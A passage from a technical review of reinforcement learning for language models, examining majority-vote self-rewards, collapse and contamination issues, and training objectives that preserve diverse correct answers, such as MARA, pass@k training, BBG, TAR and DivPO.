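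Gupta and Joshi describe the degraded problems as lost, which is too strong. A problem counts as degraded if the model solved it at least half the time at first and its success rate then fell by more than 20 percentage points, so a drop from 80% to 55% qualifies. A problem counts as learned only if its success rate rises from below 15% to at least 50%. This excludes an improvement from 20% to 90%, so the ratio of degraded to learned problems, about 31 to 1, overstates the imbalance.

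The damage also varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. Qwen3-4B already solved about three quarters of the problems reliably, so its majority answers were mostly right.

Lin and colleagues say that average accuracy hid these losses, since it rose from 43.9% to 52.1% for the Llama model and from 77.2% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. These averages are inconsistent with their other figures. Accuracy on Llama's degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, and another 36.4% of the problems started below 15% and showed no average gain. Even if every other problem did as well as its category allows, final accuracy could be at most about 31%. The same calculation gives at most about 74% for Qwen2.5-7B. The reported averages may come from a different way of scoring answers, or from earlier checkpoints, in which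 case average accuracy may have fallen by the end of training.

The losses do follow a pattern like the one in the wrong-majority column of the earlier table. For the Llama model, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing often, and 3.3% once it had settled. The researchers tried to protect correct minorities during the early phase without an answer key. They gave a small reward to answers with at least a quarter of the votes, reduced the reward while the majority was unstable, and often skipped problems where one answer had become dominant after competing with others. With these changes, 28.0% of Llama's problems showed a marked decline, down from 60.2%. The method cannot help when the correct answer gets less than a quarter of the votes.

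### What short runs and outside checks can do

Advocates of self-confidence rewards can accept most of this and still find the rewards useful for improving answers to a fixed set of questions, since a developer can train on just those questions and stop. When He and colleagues trained on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and a separate competition. Gupta and Joshi cite a much larger gain from TTRL, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

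That second result calls for caution. Given the first 60% of each problem in a standard set of 500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. This suggests that Qwen's training data included many of these problems. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, even random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on that set by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a gain in this model on these older tests is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

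Training a model toward its own majority answer can improve its accuracy even when that answer is wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every majority answer in training was wrong, but accuracy on two separate competitions had improved. They also trained on single problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and the model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right.

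This second test is weaker than it looks because those two problems were the ones that had already gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were easy to correct. The gain on whole competitions is better evidence, but part of it may come from the base model learning to finish its answers in the expected format rather than from better reasoning. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues explains early gains this way.

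Wrong votes might do little harm for a more general reason. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards share a common component. If the errors push the parameters in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and what remains can resemble training with an answer key. On this view, the dangerous errors are those that all push the same way, which fits Ding's account of collapse. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

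Leaving the final answer out of the update can also block the easiest shortcut. Ye and colleagues reward each rollout by the share of rollouts that agree with it, but exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so training can only change the reasoning before the answer. Their runs did not collapse. Over nine benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% when trained with their full method, 43.9% with an answer key and 41.4% with majority vote, even though they used the best checkpoint from the majority-vote run. The policy could still learn reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer, since agreement earns the reward.

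Shafayat and colleagues point out that a developer can use a few labelled problems to detect when accuracy peaks, stop training there, and keep most of the gain. Stopping early protects against collapse but does not correct majority answers that are wrong.

Gupta and Joshi describe three methods that do more. One requires a formal proof of the majority answer in Lean before rewarding it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained with an answer key. Some wrong answers were still accepted because of how problems were translated into formal statements. The method needs only one proof per problem rather than a check of every rollout, but it works only where a model can write such proofs.

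In the second method, a tool checks the answers, and those it accepts get more weight in the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the accepted answers were correct, yet the weighted vote beat plain majority vote for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same tool to discard answers made results worse. A weak check can shift a close vote toward the right answer, but using it as a filter would also discard many correct answers.

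The third method uses correct labels for a fifth of the training problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

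## Training objectives that keep several good answers

Ordinary training reinforces a common correct answer more than a rare one because the policy samples the common one more often. Researchers have tried to offset this by changing the reward, which problems are used for updates, the penalty for drift or the preference data. Some of these changes reduce accuracy on the first attempt, and many rely on the verifier more heavily than ordinary training does.

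### Higher rewards for rarer answers

In the running example, the reference policy gives one correct answer, A, with probability 0.30 and another, B, with probability 0.02. If the verifier scores them equally, even a perfectly trained policy keeps A 15 times as common as B. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), a method from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, aims for equal probabilities instead. Among the answers that score above a threshold, it takes the one most likely under the reference policy as an anchor, z. Each accepted answer y then earns

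r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or about 1.27. An answer's probability at the KL-regularised optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). This quantity is 0.30 × e¹⁰ for A and 0.02 × 15 × e¹⁰ for B. The two are equal, so the optimal policy gives each answer almost exactly half the time.

Training may still miss that optimum. At β = 0.001, B's bonus is only 0.0027, and a policy that always answers A gets 0.0007 less reward than the best one. GRPO would magnify the bonus, because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. But the bonus depends on the reference policy and does not shrink as B becomes common, so a magnified bonus could push the policy past the even split.

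When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model for picking 1 or 2, many MARA runs ended near an even split, whereas ordinary training nearly always settled on one number. Results on realistic tasks were weaker. On creative requests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 under GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured by sentence embeddings did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules. A text's probability under the reference model also depends on its wording and length, so MARA gives a higher reward for an odd phrasing of the same answer as well as for a different answer.

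Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose a group of 16 contains five copies of A and one of B, each with a reward of 1. Scaling raises the reward to 3.2 for each A and 16 for B, so both outcomes receive 16 in total. In theory, the policy converges to giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

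On HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks for many different explanations of the same observations, the method raised the share of valid explanations found from GRPO's 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. It needs groups of answers large enough to estimate how common an outcome is, and with groups of four it found only 18% of the causal graphs. Very rare outcomes also get unstable weights, so the best setting multiplied no reward by more than five.

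Their molecule results are harder to interpret. On one task the baseline algorithm found only one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations, but in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs the same baseline found 100 within about 1,400. The method also does little for a mathematics problem with one final answer, because every correct rollout has the same outcome even when the reasoning differs.

### Rewarding a set of answers

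Training on pass@k rewards a set of k attempts if any of them succeeds. This multiplies the usual gradient for a problem by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For k = 16, the factor is about 14 when p is 1% and 0.0005 when p is 50%, so training concentrates on hard problems.

When A and B are both correct, a policy that always gives A already has perfect pass@k, so the objective does not reward adding B. It rewards variety when the policy cannot reliably identify the correct answer. Suppose that only A is correct on 60% of a group of problems, only B is correct on the other 40%, and the policy cannot distinguish the two kinds. Always answering A succeeds 60% of the time, however many attempts are made. The best policy for pass@2 gives A with 60% probability and B with 40% on each attempt, which raises pass@2 to 76% but lowers pass@1 to 52%.

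Puri and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a model to list several different answers in one response. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list. When a question has only one right answer, this is the same as a pass@k reward. The table shows the average number of correct answers in a set of three, followed by the accuracy of a single answer. The model trained to give one answer either answered three separate times or was prompted for three answers at once.

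| Task | Trained for one answer, sampled three times | Trained for one answer, asked for three | Trained to give three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 / 50% | 0.67 / 42% | 0.79 / 42% |
| Questions with missing information | 0.17 / 19% | 0.23 / 17% | 0.27 / 19% |
| Short programs | 0.98 / 29% | 0.95 / 35% | 1.35 / 49% |

For diagnosis, the longer list lowers the accuracy of the first answer by eight points, but it uses 677 tokens instead of 1,191 because the model does not repeat its reasoning for every answer. The programs may be less varied than they look, because Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In their example, two of the three "diverse" programs do the same thing, comparing the lengths of two numbers written as text.

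A second version has the model give a probability with each answer and penalises the squared error of those probabilities. For diagnosis, this reduced the calibration error of the whole set from 0.13 to 0.02. On questions with missing information, the error fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to one, even though the right answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time.

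### Updating only on unsolved problems

Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that most updates go to problems the policy can already solve if given many attempts. Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which follows from this finding, weights each problem by how much an update could still raise pass@k, estimated from the number of successes in eight rollouts. With k = 16, the value in their experiments, the weight is 6 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. Problems with four or more successes get no update.

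BBG builds on W-RF, a method that reduces the weight of rewards for correct answers to 0.3 times the usual value. The table compares BBG with W-RF after the full training run and with W-RF stopped after a quarter of it. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training | 500-problem set | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
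| W-RF, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

BBG keeps pass@256 at or slightly above the starting model's level, but its pass@1 is one to two points lower than full W-RF's. Early stopping recovers much of the same coverage with far less computation. BBG's lead over early stopping in pass@256 is at most 1.7 points, and the paper's two tables differ by 0.9 points in their full W-RF results on OlympiadBench. BBG's lead over the starting model is larger on a 2025 competition, 63.3% against 53.3%, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 30.

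### Other penalties and stored solutions

Li, Zhou and colleagues replace the usual KL penalty with a divergence that penalises the policy for dropping answers that the starting model gives often. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem. If the model solves a problem nearly every time, they store a correct answer and penalise the policy for making it less likely. With forward KL, this penalty amounts to imitating the stored answer. On all other problems, the policy trains on reward with no penalty.

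The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on database queries. The model was trained on BIRD and tested on both BIRD and Spider, which was not in the training data. The table gives accuracy for the policy's single most likely answer, then pass@16. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure based on KL divergence.

| Training | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 93.2 |
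| GRPO | 58.5 / 67.7 | 73.0 / 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 / 71.8 | 71.0 / 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 / 72.4 | 76.0 / 84.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon, all problems in both sets | 57.4 / 76.6 | 71.8 / 90.3 |

On BIRD, forward KL did no better than reverse KL at 16 attempts. It had an advantage on Spider and in mathematics. The average mathematics score fell from 60.4% to 52.4% after GRPO training on queries, but was 61.0% after training with forward KL. The method therefore seems most useful for preventing a model from forgetting other skills. It stores answers only to problems the model already solves reliably, so it does not directly protect rare solutions to hard problems. The method in the last row keeps the most coverage, but its single answers are less accurate than GRPO's.

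Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), from Li, Galhotra and Cardie, does store solutions to harder problems. It samples 128 answers per problem from the starting model and keeps up to three dissimilar correct ones. During training, it reinforces a stored solution only if the policy now assigns it a lower probability than the starting model did, and it concentrates on the tokens that lost the most probability. For 7,500 training problems, it must generate 960,000 answers in advance. The 128 samples for a problem have a 92% chance of including B, which has a probability of 2%, but only a 12% chance of including an answer with a probability of 0.1%.

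Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with TAR averaged 41.2% at one attempt and 61.1% at eight, compared with 37.9% and 60.2% for GRPO. TAR recovered about 43% of the embedding diversity that GRPO had lost. Constantly replaying every stored solution preserved slightly more diversity but lowered accuracy to GRPO's level. Li, Galhotra and Cardie also tested the divergence method of Li, Zhou and colleagues, and it scored below GRPO at eight attempts for both of the models they trained. A method's ranking can evidently depend on the model, the task and who tunes it.

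*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which acts only when the policy gives a wrong answer. It lowers the probability of the tokens in that answer and, at each position, raises the total probability of the other tokens among the eight that the reference policy considers most likely. The paper reports up to 6% higher pass@1 than with a KL penalty, and a recovery of 1.5% to 3.3% in pass@k. However, the method rewards only the total, which is just as high if a single token has all of it. The upward push on each token is also proportional to its current probability, so tokens that have become very unlikely gain little.

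### Preferring unusual answers of good quality

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the pairs used in preference training for open-ended writing. Ordinary DPO typically pairs the best answer with the worst. The paper's method, DivPO, pairs the most unusual of the answers with rewards close to the highest with the most typical of those close to the lowest, and trains the model to prefer the first. Widening the range of rewards that count as close increases variety but lowers quality.

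In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 10,000 requests for random personas. The share of names, cities and occupations that were unique was 24% before training, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO. Both methods sampled new answers during training. The only training requirement was a correctly formatted answer with all three fields, so this test shows little about quality. In a test where models listed words for a story, DivPO's lists were 75% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6% lower on quality.

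*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead assigns the model a numbered role in the prompt, such as "You are role 3". During training, the model answers each request in six roles, and each answer earns a diversity reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five. An answer earns this reward only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on five answers from the model before this training. Training also penalises length, switching language and odd formatting, which are easy ways to make answers look different. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained 8-billion-parameter model named 40 different ones, compared with about 18 before training.

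On a set of open-ended tasks, the method scored 0.48 for embedding diversity, against 0.27 for the best DivPO model, and it was seven points more accurate on general benchmarks. Its training reward included embedding distance, which gives it some advantage in the diversity comparison, but it also led on a Vendi-based measure. Users who want a single answer can leave out the role, so variety need not change the model's default behaviour.

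### When the rare accepted answer is wrong

A method that makes rare accepted answers more common also makes rare false positives more common. Suppose the verifier in the running example accepts 2.5% of wrong answers. Since 68% of the reference policy's answers are wrong, accepted errors make up 1.7% of its output. About 95% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, mostly because A is so common. Excluding A, the accepted answers are B, at 2% of output, and the errors, at 1.7%, so nearly half are wrong.

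If those errors are 17 different answers at 0.1% each, MARA's optimum gives A, B and every error the same probability, so the policy is correct only 2 times in 19. Uncapped inverse probability scaling has the same target. Simply discarding rejected answers would leave the policy correct 95% of the time. The accuracy of these methods depends on how many different wrong answers the verifier accepts, and wrong answers usually far outnumber right ones.

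Verifier errors affect the other methods to different degrees. At the same error rate, a problem the policy cannot solve has an 18% chance of having at least one wrong answer accepted in eight samples. BBG would count a single accepted answer as a success, and it gives a problem with one success 11 times the weight of a problem with three. TAR would find about three wrongly accepted answers among 128 samples, enough to fill every slot for that problem, and would then protect them throughout training. Li, Zhou and colleagues' method is safer because it stores answers only for problems where the model nearly always succeeds. DivPO and role-based training favour unusual text that a reward model scores highly, and reward models are least reliable on such text.

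The headline results report accuracy, coverage, average reward or diversity, not how often rare accepted answers are correct. Much of the evidence comes from exact checks, such as HypoSpace's complete lists of valid answers, where false positives should be few. GX-Chen and colleagues scored their chat model with a second reward model not used in training, and MARA did better than GRPO on it, but that average does not separate rare answers from common ones. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable answers if the reward favours them. A direct test would group accepted answers by their probability under the reference policy and use an accurate checker to measure how many in each group are correct.

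### Small experiments and cheaper alternatives

The evidence for BBG, TAR and *Anchored Policy Optimization* comes only from mathematics, with models of at most 7 billion parameters (1.5 billion for TAR). Li, Zhou and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and included database queries. There are also results for diagnosis, writing and molecules, but none of these studies shows how the methods affect a frontier model.

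Prompting for varied answers requires no training and sometimes provides part of the benefit. In Puri and colleagues' tests, asking for three answers gave about 30% of the gain from multi-answer training on diagnosis and 60% on questions with missing information, but none on programming tasks. A prompting method that uses random text to vary the answers produced only about 16 shades of blue, fewer than the untrained model gave without it. Prompting also barely helped Zhou and Li's Countdown policy.

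Raising the temperature is just as easy but less selective. A temperature of 1.5 reduces 1,000-to-1 odds between two tokens to 100 to 1 at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. Lanchantin and colleagues found that quality fell sharply when they tried to get varied personas this way. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues recovered only part of the lost coverage by raising the temperature.

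Merging a trained model with an earlier checkpoint is another option that takes little compute, but the evidence for it here is limited. When Zhou and Li merged their final Countdown policy with an earlier checkpoint, accuracy did not fall, but the merged model recovered only about a fifth of the coverage of valid solutions that the policy had lost since that checkpoint.
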